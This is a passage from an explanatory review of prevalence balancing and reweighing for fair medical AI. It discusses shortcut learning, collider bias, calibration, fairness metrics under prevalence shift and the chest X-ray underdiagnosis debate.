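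Schrouff and colleagues also divide the inputs into three parts. Some features are connected to the outcome but not to the group, like the shadow. Others are connected only to the group, like the bone shape. The rest are connected to both, like heart width, which depends on sex and heart disease.

### Conditions under which balancing works

Let Y be the outcome, Z the group, S the features connected only to the outcome, and R all the other features. Balancing is enough if the original data meet two conditions, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "once we know":

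S ⊥ Z | Y

R ⊥ (Y, S) | Z

The first condition requires the signs of disease to have the same distribution in both groups, among cases and among non-cases. The second requires that once we know a person's group, the remaining features provide no further information about the disease or its signs. Bone shape meets the second condition, but heart width does not, because a wide heart suggests disease even when we know the patient's sex.

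A short calculation shows why these conditions are enough. In the balanced data, the probability of seeing S, R and Y together is the sum over the groups z of

P(R | z) × P(S | Y) × P(z) × P(Y),

which equals P(R) × P(S | Y) × P(Y). R now appears only in a factor of its own, so it carries no information about Y, and the best possible model uses S alone.

Schrouff and colleagues prove that when balancing stops a model using group membership as a shortcut, the model has the same average error across populations that differ only in how strongly group and outcome are linked. No other model has a lower worst-case error across these populations. But a model that uses group membership can still be more accurate where the link holds.

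The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing sometimes works without them. They also describe an ideal model. A real network has to learn features that let its final layers separate signs of disease from signs of the group, and balancing cannot guarantee that the network will learn them.

### Making two things independent does not remove a cause

In a causal task, balancing does not delete the arrows that connect group and outcome in the causal graph. Suppose that smoking and polluted air both cause a lung disease. Groups A and B are the same size and half of each group smokes, but group A breathes dirtier air.

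| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for smokers, original data | 70% | 35% |
| Risk for non-smokers, original data | 30% | 5% |
| Share who smoke, original data | 50% | 50% |
| Risk for smokers, balanced data | 56% | 54% |
| Risk for non-smokers, balanced data | 19% | 10% |
| Share who smoke, balanced data | 44% | 57% |

Cleaning group A's air would remove the cause of the gap and leave half of each group smoking. Reweighing instead gives less weight to ill people in group A, and because many of them smoke, it also reduces the total weight given to smokers in that group. The reverse happens in group B. Smoking and group were unrelated in the original data, but reweighing links them. Group also still helps predict the disease, since non-smokers in A have nearly twice the risk of those in B.

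Statisticians call an outcome with two separate causes a collider, and selecting or weighting people by it creates a statistical link between its causes. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which a feature and a group, generated independently, both influenced the outcome. After balancing the data, they detected no link between group and outcome (p = 0.34) but found clear evidence of a new link between group and feature (p < 0.0001).

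### Four constructed tests

To see how much this matters in practice, Schrouff and colleagues built four tasks with known causal structures. Three used pictures of handwritten digits, and the network had to classify each digit as below 5 or not. A strip of red or blue noise at the top of the picture represented the group. The fourth used Amazon clothing reviews, and the model had to predict whether readers had marked each review as helpful. The researchers marked the group in these reviews by adding one of two suffixes to common words such as "the" and "my".

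They tested each model on data like its training data and on data in which the group marker had no link to the outcome. The worst group is the combination of marker and outcome with the lowest accuracy. The last column gives the difference in mean score between groups, averaged over the two outcomes, so zero is ideal.

| Task and training data | Accuracy, data like training | Accuracy, no link | Worst group, no link | Score gap, no link |
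|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 94% | 72% | 38% | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Reviews, classes balanced only | 66% | 56% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Reviews, prevalence balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second shortcut, balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% | 0.09 |
| Digits with mixed features, balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |

The simple digit task meets both conditions. In the original data, 95% of low digits and 10% of high digits had red noise, and the network relied heavily on the colour. Balancing the data almost eliminated this reliance. A simple classifier could predict the colour almost perfectly from the original network's internal features, but did no better than guessing when given features from the network trained on balanced data.

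The review task is causal. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 9% to 40%, but overall accuracy on data like the training data fell from 66% to 57%. Some of that fall reflects only the loss of the shortcut, because the suffixes still predicted the outcome in that data. On reviews where the suffixes did not predict the outcome, the balanced model was slightly more accurate.

A second experiment gives better evidence that balancing can reduce accuracy. The researchers added a training penalty for scoring the two groups differently and tested the models at many strengths of the link between suffix and outcome. With the same penalty, models trained on the original reviews were generally more accurate than models trained on balanced ones.

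In the third task, the pictures also had a green cross on the left or right, and its position depended partly on whether the digit was low or high. Balancing by colour left most of that pattern in place. The network used the cross, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 65% when the cross no longer helped. The medical equivalent would be balancing disease prevalence by sex while one type of scanner still produces most of the scans of ill people.

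In the fourth task, the noise colour depended on both the digit and the group, so that red appeared only with low digits from one group. Even with prevalence perfectly balanced, the training data contained no high digits with red noise, so the network could use red to identify low digits. When the test pictures included high digits with red noise, the network misclassified essentially all of them.

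### Adding a penalty can help or hurt

Schrouff and colleagues then combined balanced data with a penalty for differences between the groups' scores. For the digit tasks, they compared the groups' scores separately among low digits and among high digits. In the task with mixed features, a moderate penalty markedly improved accuracy in the worst group. In the task with the green cross, it reduced that accuracy to chance, and they suspect that the network came to rely on the cross alone.

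For the reviews, a penalty that pushed the two groups' overall scores together worked well on the original data, where accuracy stayed about the same however strong the link was. On balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy depend more on the link.

In the smoking example, half of each group smokes in the original data, so a model can use smoking fully and still give both groups the same average score. After balancing, 44% of one group and 57% of the other smoke, and the model can equalise the averages only by underweighting smoking. A developer with a causal task should therefore apply such a penalty to the original data, if at all.

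### The gap that remained in CelebA

Developers rarely know the causal diagram behind real data. Schrouff and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much rarer among men than among women, to show how a developer might work out why balancing fell short. They tested every model on a balanced set of photographs.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Score gap | Recovering gender from the features (0.5 is guessing) |
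|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 79% | 31% | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Balanced pictures | 84% | 67% | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Balanced pictures, after pretraining | 87% | 73% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Original pictures with a penalty | 81% | 15% | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Balancing more than doubled accuracy in the worst group but left it 17 points below overall accuracy. The researchers assumed that the task was anti-causal, since hair colour determines the pixels. That left three possible explanations for the gap: the network had learned poor features, some features mixed hair colour with gender, or there was a second confounder.

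To test whether poor features explained the score gap, the researchers pretrained the network on a large general collection of images before training it on the balanced pictures. This improved accuracy but barely changed the gap, so poor features were probably not the main problem. They then trained on the original pictures with a penalty. If mixed features were to blame, a moderate penalty should have left a model that worked well in every group, whereas a second confounder should have caused accuracy in the worst group to collapse. Accuracy in that group fell to 15%, which pointed to a second confounder.

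This diagnosis is tentative. The researchers checked the 39 other attributes recorded for each picture and found none that clearly explained the gap, so the confounder might be unrecorded or a combination of small effects. The test set had only 400 pictures, so the smallest gender and hair colour group had at most 100. The 15% figure also had a standard deviation of 17 points across training runs.

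If a developer can identify the second confounder, the obvious remedy is to balance on both attributes, although this creates many small cells.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) avoids these cells with permutation weighting. This method randomly shuffles the outcomes among the records, which breaks every link between outcomes and attributes, and trains a classifier to tell the original pairings from the shuffled ones. The more a real record's pairing resembles a shuffled one, the more weight the record gets. The method can handle several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age, but the weights will still be unstable if some combinations are very rare.

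A developer may not be able to draw a convincing causal diagram. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that causal frameworks are hard to apply in practice and suggest measuring how far apart the groups are in a pretrained network's internal features. Across four image and text datasets, a group's share of the training data tended to matter more when the groups were further apart. But the researchers varied group sizes rather than prevalence, so their measure doesn't show whether balancing prevalence will remove a shortcut.

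### Medical images after balancing

Experiments on medical images also support the idea that a gap in prevalence can create a demographic shortcut. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. In some training sets, most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, and the test sets reversed this pattern.

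Performance was significantly lower than for networks trained and tested on similar mixes. Skewing the data by race had a smaller effect, but the main dataset included only 85 Black people, so the researchers could not skew it as strongly.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly group membership was linked to the outcome in the training data. In their most skewed chest X-ray data, 4,975 of 5,000 images of women showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 25 of 5,000 images of men. In the balanced version, half of each sex had the condition. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose as the training data approached balance. The same happened with brain scans and celebrity photographs.

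The balanced networks still contained plenty of information about sex, however. A simple classifier could infer sex from the features of one chest X-ray network with an AUROC of 0.92 after the most skewed training and 0.91 after balanced training. For another type of network, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.76. Judged only by this measure, balancing would seem to have done almost nothing in the first network, but Achara and colleagues conclude that the presence of such information does not reliably show whether a model uses a shortcut.

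They also ranked image regions by their importance to the disease model and by their importance to a network trained to recognise sex. After accounting for what a balanced disease model used, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.9 in the most skewed chest X-ray data, and the correlation fell towards zero as the data became more balanced.

A skew of 99.5% against 0.5% is far greater than almost any real gap in prevalence between the sexes. These experiments show that balancing can stop a model from using a very strong shortcut, but a developer whose groups have prevalences of 20% and 10% should expect a smaller benefit.

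### Exact balance is often unnecessary

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied how far training data can depart from balance before performance suffers. They analysed an idealised classifier with two bell-shaped features, one indicating the outcome and the other the group, and averaged its accuracy equally over the four combinations of group and outcome. This average was 92.1% when the four combinations were equally common in the training data. A tenth of the mixes they tried reached at least 91.8%, including some far from balanced.

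Applying their formula to two groups of equal size, with a prevalence of 50% overall, shows how the harm grows.

| Prevalence in the two groups | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 80% and 20% | 90.4% | 85.3% |
| 95% and 5% | 84.1% | 70.9% |

In this model, a gap of 20 points does little harm, so a developer could cap extreme weights and accept a small remaining gap. This result depends on the sign of disease being as clear as the sign of group membership. If the disease is much harder to see, the classifier will rely more on group membership.

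Some of the mixes that worked well for Pan and colleagues have unequal group sizes but equal prevalence. If half of each group has the outcome, the ideal classifier ignores the group and is 92.1% accurate in every cell, even if one group supplies 80% of the records. Their measure also penalises low prevalence, which is a separate problem from the shortcut. At 12% prevalence in both groups, the ideal classifier still ignores the group, but its average accuracy is 87% because it misses 24% of cases at a 50% threshold.

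In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a setting in which balance was the worst choice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. They counted a run as successful if the model at some point correctly answered all 2,048 questions in a test where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

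| Share of training examples where the shortcut works | Successful runs, one layer and one attention head | Successful runs, two layers and two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that a network quickly learns the examples in which the shortcut works, which then contribute little to further training. The exceptions dominate what it learns next, and a large enough network can learn the real rule from them. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it.

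The result probably has little bearing on diagnosis. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information, so the larger models that failed there were not misled by it but had never learned the rule. The task also has an exact rule that explains every example, whereas even a perfect reading of a scan leaves some diagnoses uncertain. And for the one-layer models, balance was the best choice.

### The chest-drain shortcut as a calibration problem

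Kina and Petersen explain shortcuts differently, and their explanation suggests that a developer can sometimes remove a shortcut without changing the training data. They studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain into the chest. A model trained on ordinary X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse.

They explain that standard training tends to calibrate a model within any group it can recognise, so that the average score in each group matches the group's prevalence. In the training data, three quarters of the cases had a drain, compared with a quarter of the non-cases. Prevalence was therefore higher among patients with a drain (75%, compared with 25% among the rest, if there were equal numbers of cases and non-cases), so a model calibrated in both groups must give them higher scores on average.

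Suppose the appearance of the lungs triples the odds of a collapse for an ill patient without a drain and halves them for a healthy patient with one. The ill patient scores 50% and the healthy one 60%, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. If both subgroups had a prevalence of 50%, the ill patient would score 75% and the healthy one 33%.

Kina and Petersen therefore recalibrated an ordinary model separately for patients with and without a drain, giving ill and healthy patients equal total weight in each subgroup. They tested it on patients who fit the shortcut (ill with a drain or healthy without one) and on patients who contradict it (ill without a drain or healthy with one). The table gives the AUROC for one network they trained in full and two large pretrained networks in which they trained only the final layers.

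| Network | Fits shortcut, before | Fits shortcut, after | Contradicts shortcut, before | Contradicts shortcut, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Before recalibration, the fully trained network ranked patients who contradicted the shortcut much worse than chance. Its near-perfect 0.995 had depended largely on the drain. After recalibration, without any retraining, it ranked these patients as well as those who fit the shortcut, so it must have learned real signs of a collapsed lung, even though the drain had outweighed them in its scores.

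After recalibration, the models built on pretrained networks ranked patients who contradicted the shortcut more accurately than patients who fitted it. One possible reason is that a drain helps the lung to re-expand, so a collapse may be easier to see in patients who don't yet have a drain. If so, Schrouff and colleagues' first condition is not met here, because the disease looks different in the two subgroups.

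Kina and Petersen also compared recalibration with retraining the last layer of the fully trained network on a small balanced set. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.81 on cases that fit the shortcut but only 0.45 on those that contradict it. Balancing the last layer can therefore leave much of a shortcut in place, though a larger balanced set might have done better.

The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so the AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is much larger than that. The drain labels came from another model with an AUROC of 0.84, but the researchers kept only its most confident predictions.

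Any correction by group requires knowing each new patient's group, which here means whether they have a drain. A radiographer could record this, or a second model could detect it, but any patient put in the wrong group would get the wrong correction. Among demographic attributes, hospitals usually record age and sex, but data on race is often missing or unreliable.

A drain also differs from a patient's age or sex. Doctors usually insert it because they have already found the collapsed lung, so the patients who most need the model are those without a drain. Age comes before disease and can change the risk of it. Equalising prevalence between patients with and without a drain removes a clue that would be useless for finding untreated patients, while equalising it between people aged 65 and 85 would remove a real difference in their risk of Alzheimer's disease.

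## Testing a model trained on balanced data

A model trained on the reweighed records of 10,000 people will look well calibrated if a developer tests it on data with the same 12% prevalence in each group. The developer will find that its scores are too low for group A and too high for group B only by testing it on data with the real prevalences, 20% in A and 10% in B.

### What each test set can show

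| Test set | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Representative of the deployment population | The errors and calibration each group will experience | Why the groups differ |
| Equal prevalence in every group | Whether a gap between groups remains once prevalence is the same | How the model will perform in use |
| Diagnoses confirmed independently of the original records | Whether the model finds cases that doctors missed | Much about small groups, because confirming diagnoses is expensive |

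Every developer needs the representative test set. The developer can then create the equal-prevalence version without collecting new data, by weighting the representative set's records with the reweighing formula and calculating the weights from that set's own counts.

Even on representative data, a difference in performance between groups doesn't prove that a model is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to work out what should match between groups if a model is as good as it can be. That depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership.

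| How the groups differ | Model | What should match between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the inputs, such as how many people smoke | Best possible model | Performance among people with the same inputs |
| Only in prevalence, with the disease looking the same | Any model that ignores the group | Error rates among cases and among non-cases |
| In any of the ways they studied | Best possible model that uses the group | The share of cases among people with the same score |

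Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the test records so that the groups match on whatever explains the difference, then measuring performance again. Equalising prevalence is enough when the groups differ only in prevalence. If one group is also younger, the developer needs to match on age too.

Weighting cannot correct a test set for an unknown selection bias. If a record's chance of being included in the data depends on both group and outcome, a model can be perfectly calibrated on the test records but miscalibrated in the population.

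### Measures that move with prevalence

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% wherever a hospital uses it. The share of its positive calls that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, still depends on the prevalence p:

p × 0.8 / (p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.1).

| Prevalence | Share of people flagged | Positive calls that are correct | Negative calls that are wrong | Accuracy |
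|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 47% | 2% | 89% |
| 20% | 24% | 67% | 5% | 88% |
| 50% | 45% | 89% | 18% | 85% |

A study that tests this model on equal numbers of cases and non-cases will report that 89% of its positive calls are correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, more than half of its positive calls will be false alarms.

The same arithmetic creates a gap between groups when their prevalences differ, but not when they are equal. With prevalences of 20% in A and 10% in B, 67% of positive calls are correct in A and 47% in B, although the model detects the disease equally well in both.

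Now suppose that the false positive rate in B is 15%. Then only 37% of B's positive calls are correct, 29 points below A's figure. If both groups had a prevalence of 20%, the figures would be 67% for A and 57% for B. So the difference in prevalence explains about 20 of the 29 points, and B's higher false positive rate explains the rest. A developer who knows each group's error rates can make this comparison with the formula alone.

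### Which fairness measures survive a change in prevalence

Asiaee and Aryan prove a general version of this result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. If prevalence changes in one or both groups, a fixed model's true and false positive rates within each group stay the same, and therefore so does its AUROC within each group. A model that satisfied equalised odds or equal opportunity before the change will still do so afterwards.

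Demographic parity and equal predictive values generally don't hold when prevalence changes. With true and false positive rates of 80% and 10%, each extra percentage point of prevalence in a group raises the share of the group that the model flags by 0.7 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a change in prevalence only if the changes in the two groups exactly offset each other. In their simulations, the equalised-odds gap stayed at about 3 percentage points however much prevalence changed, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to over 20.

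The proof assumes that cases in each group look the same before and after the change, and that non-cases do too. This is plausible if a disease spreads, but not if doctors start looking harder for it. When ultrasound increased the number of recorded thyroid cancers, many of the new cases were small tumours. A model trained on larger tumours might miss more of the small ones, which would lower its true positive rate.

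The developer also needs to test the scores and thresholds that the hospital will use, because changing either after the test can change the miss rates. In the example with four test results, the balanced model misses the same share of cases in both groups. If the developer then recalibrates its scores to the real prevalences and keeps the 20% threshold, the standard model's unequal miss rates return.

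When the assumption holds, a hospital can estimate its current error count without waiting for new diagnoses. It needs the old error rates, each group's current size and an estimate of current prevalence, which Asiaee and Aryan get from unlabelled records. In their experiments, 500 unlabelled records per group appeared to be enough.

### Training at equal prevalence and testing with a gap

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues tested similar predictions in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. They tried two methods. Overall removal makes a model's features look the same in both groups as a whole. Removal within outcomes makes them look the same among cases and, separately, among non-cases, so the groups can still differ in how common cases are.

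This table compares the two methods after the researchers deleted half of the positive examples from the lower-prevalence group. Each cell lists the results for standard training, overall removal and removal within outcomes, in that order, averaged over three training runs.

| Outcome and groups | AUROC | Equalised-odds gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
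| High-level job, by sex | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Violent crime in a community, by racial make-up | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Credit default, by sex | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 15 / 11 / 4 |
| Fluid in the lungs, by sex | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 10 / 5 / 2 |
| Enlarged heart, by sex | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 9 / 5 / 1 |

Removal within outcomes gave the smallest gap in every dataset except the crime data, whose test set had only 400 communities. It also reduced accuracy only slightly. Overall removal did worse because it pushes a model towards demographic parity.

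Parikh and colleagues then trained models at equal prevalence and tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence, as happens when a balanced model is used in a clinic where prevalence differs between groups. With removal within outcomes, the equalised-odds gap stayed small, at 5 points with equal prevalence and 3 points with the largest difference, but the difference in positive calls grew from 1 point to 32. With overall removal, the difference in positive calls grew from 2 points to 19, so the method did not maintain the parity it is meant to guarantee. Calibration also diverged between the groups as the prevalence gap widened.

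These results confirm the arithmetic but cannot show how often it applies. The researchers changed prevalence by deleting examples, which leaves the remaining cases looking the same, so the experiment meets the key assumption by design. They suggest that new diagnostic criteria could change prevalence similarly in practice, but new criteria often bring in milder cases, which would break the assumption.

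The choice of threshold can also reverse a comparison. On the income data, overall removal produced a gap of 40 points at the threshold the researchers chose using validation data, compared with 28 for standard training. At a threshold of 50%, the gap was 6 points for overall removal and 39 for standard training. The gap for overall removal shrank because the model made few positive predictions for anyone, not because the method had become fairer.

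### The dispute over missed disease on chest X-rays

A difference in error rates can be hard to interpret, as a dispute that began in 2021 shows. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public datasets separately and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows no disease. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy, and they called the rate of these errors the underdiagnosis rate.

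In the MIMIC-CXR dataset, from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. In a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the estimate for people over 80 was based on very few patients.

In groups where the models declared a larger share of ill patients healthy, they also declared a smaller share of healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random labelling errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. But the same pattern appears whenever one group's scores are higher than another's and the models use the same threshold for both, whatever the reason for the difference in scores.

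They also reported that the share of ill people among those declared healthy followed a different pattern, favouring women over men and younger people over older ones, which they attributed to prevalence. In CheXpert, a dataset from a Californian hospital, 7% of X-rays of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% for Black women under 40. Suppose a model recognises 80% of healthy patients in both groups but declares 20% of ill patients healthy in the older group and 30% in the younger. Of the people it declares healthy, 77% are ill in the older group and 59% in the younger. A "no finding" result is therefore more reliable for the younger group, even though that group has the higher underdiagnosis rate.

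#### The reply about biased data

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not identify the cause of these differences. The groups differed in age and in the prevalence of each disease, and doctors might also have missed more disease in some groups. Resampling or new thresholds can address differences in the population, but missed diagnoses call for new labels.

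Their main objection concerned the test data, which came from the same records as the training data. If doctors overlooked disease in one group and the records list those patients as healthy, a model that copies the doctors' mistakes will match the test labels and may show no gap, while one that correctly detects the disease will be scored as wrong and may seem biased. To interpret the gap as underdiagnosis, the researchers had to assume that the test labels were sound. But then the training labels were sound too, and the model could not have learned to underdiagnose from them.

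This objection is persuasive against the claim that models had learned doctors' bias, but weaker against the claim that they harmed some groups, because a model can learn to treat groups differently even from accurate labels if prevalence differs between them. Bernhardt and colleagues also accepted that the models might be unfair. Label quality was another concern, because software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. For "no finding", the software scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' own labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

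*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022) is a second reply, published in the same journal. *Diagnosis*, a news article by Lee (2022), reports that the original researchers accepted several of the critics' points about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models in clinics.

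#### What resampling the test sets changed

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the critics' explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They resampled the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test sets to balance the racial groups in size, age and disease prevalence. They used one threshold for everyone, chosen to give an overall false positive rate of 20%.

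| Error | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill but declared healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill but declared healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed fluid around the lungs, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Missed fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

For "no finding", the difference between Black and White patients disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 on MIMIC-CXR. For fluid around the lungs, the difference hardly changed.

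Glocker and colleagues balanced several things at once, so their results don't show which one mattered. Differences in the prevalence of "no finding" within the test set cannot explain the original gap by themselves because, by the invariance result, adding healthy patients to a group doesn't change the share of its ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy.

Age is a more likely explanation. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the other groups, and the model's scores for "no finding" tended to be higher for younger patients. Prevalence could still have contributed through training, because a model that can recognise young patients will learn that more of them are healthy. A different mix of diseases among the ill patients could also have contributed.

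Even with the gap explained, the model would still classify 25% of ill Black patients' X-rays as healthy, compared with 19% for White patients, at a hospital with patients like those in MIMIC-CXR. The original test set shows who would be harmed, while the resampled one suggests that a developer should look at how the model handles age.

For fluid around the lungs, the resampled AUROC on CheXpert was slightly lower for Black patients than for White patients (0.85 against 0.87), so the model was somewhat worse at detecting it in Black patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the resampled AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients (0.90 against 0.89), and the model also raised fewer false alarms for them. The problem in that dataset was mainly that Black patients' scores were too low for the shared threshold.

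Resampling also made the estimates look more precise than they were. For fluid around the lungs in Black patients on CheXpert, the 95% interval for the true positive rate narrowed from 68–74% to 71–73%. The resampled test set repeated the same patients rather than adding new ones, so the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty.

#### Where the question stands

Later studies still find the gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that, for a newer kind of model that learns from images and text, the underdiagnosis rate on MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have repeatedly documented such differences, but that audits have also found labelling errors and demographic imbalance in the same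 datasets.

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Among groups defined by both sex and race, the difference was 26 points on MIMIC-CXR and 12 on CheXpert. Pretraining on artificial X-rays reduced it to 21 and 10 points, although the confidence intervals with and without this pretraining overlap.

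The gap between the highest and lowest groups also exaggerates small differences. If six groups had the same true rate and each estimate had a standard error of 3 points, the highest and lowest estimates would still differ by nearly 8 points on average. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points, but it could explain much of a smaller one.

There is therefore little doubt now that the gap exists, but its cause is still uncertain. Prevalence also varies between the datasets. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) gives the share of X-rays with no finding as 10% in CheXpert, 40% in MIMIC-CXR and 54% in the National Institutes of Health data, so predictive values from one dataset are a poor guide to those in another. To find out whether models miss disease that doctors also missed, researchers would need independently confirmed diagnoses for enough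 patients in each group, because more tests against the labels in the original records cannot show this.

### What to report

A report on a model trained on balanced data should give readers:

- Each group's false negative and false positive rates before and after balancing, on the same representative test patients and at the thresholds the service will use. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it barely moved in the simulations where balancing made the model miss more cases in a higher-prevalence minority.
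- Calibration in each group on representative data, including the intercept and slope, both before and after any recalibration.
- The number of cases and non-cases in each group, for the training and test data separately. These should be counts of real people, without copies, artificial records or repeat scans.
- Confidence intervals for each group's error rates and for the change that balancing caused. If a model misses 8 of a group's 20 cases, the 95% interval for its false negative rate runs from about 19% to 64%.
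- The assumed prevalence in each group of the deployment population, the survey or registry it came from, and how the results would change if it were wrong.

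## Choosing between balancing and other remedies

A test can show that a model performs poorly for one group without showing that prevalence balancing will help. The group may have too few records or too many wrong labels, or its patients may show different signs of the disease. Other remedies suit these problems better, but some require knowing each new patient's group.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Group needed in training? | Group needed at prediction? | Main cost |
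|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence balancing | A false gap from missing records, or a shortcut that will fail in use | Yes | Only to correct scores by group | Wrong probabilities if the gap is real |
| Collecting more data | Too few records, or missing kinds of patient | Yes, to choose whom to recruit | No | Time and money |
| Correcting labels | Missed or wrong diagnoses | Only to compare error rates | No | Expert time |
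| Group as an input | Real differences that the other inputs miss | Yes | Yes | The model also learns false gaps |
| Separate models | Signs of disease that differ between groups | Yes | Yes | Few cases for small groups |
| Group-specific thresholds | Unequal error rates in a finished model | Yes, to set the thresholds | Yes | Different decisions at the same risk |
| Training for the worst-off group | Much higher error in one group | Usually | No | Often no gain, and sometimes worse calibration |

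### Collecting records and correcting labels

New records and corrected labels add information, whereas the other remedies only use a developer's existing information differently. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduces *AEquity*, a measure meant to identify whose records would help most. The researchers train a small network to compress and reconstruct each group's data, and use how its error falls with sample size to estimate how hard the group's data are to learn. They repeat this for the pooled groups. They recommend collecting equal numbers from each group if the pooled data are easier to learn than either group's data alone, and prioritising the harder group if pooling makes learning harder.

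They calculated the measure from 512 chest X-rays of Black patients and 512 of White patients, then used it to choose 30,000 X-rays for training. The difference in AUROC between the groups narrowed for all nine findings, by 29% to 97%, but some of these changes were tiny in absolute terms. The 97% reduction was for an enlarged heart, where Black patients' AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.76 and matched White patients'. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the difference narrowed, but AUROC fell by 0.04 in both groups.

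The researchers also compared *AEquity* with simply balancing group sizes, using a larger network. AUROC for Black patients was higher with *AEquity* for pneumonia (0.784 against 0.771) and slightly lower for atelectasis, a partial lung collapse (0.840 against 0.846).

The evidence from a US health survey is harder to interpret. The measure was 7.0 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for the two groups combined. These values favour collecting more data from White participants under the published rule, but the researchers prioritised Black participants. They also selected records from existing archives, so their tests did not include the difficulty of recruiting people who may have good reasons to distrust medical research.

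Changing the mix of the training data can also overcorrect. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* tested four dementia models after balancing the training data by socioeconomic status. Balancing narrowed the difference in error between poorer and richer patients, but in several cases reversed it.

Checking a sample of labels first can show whether more records would help. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit in which a radiologist read 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of those labels were correct. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed poorly. Better labels might therefore narrow the performance gap between age groups, but there is little reason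 from this audit to expect the same for ethnicity. The radiologist did not see the X-rays, so the audit could not detect disease that the original reports had missed.

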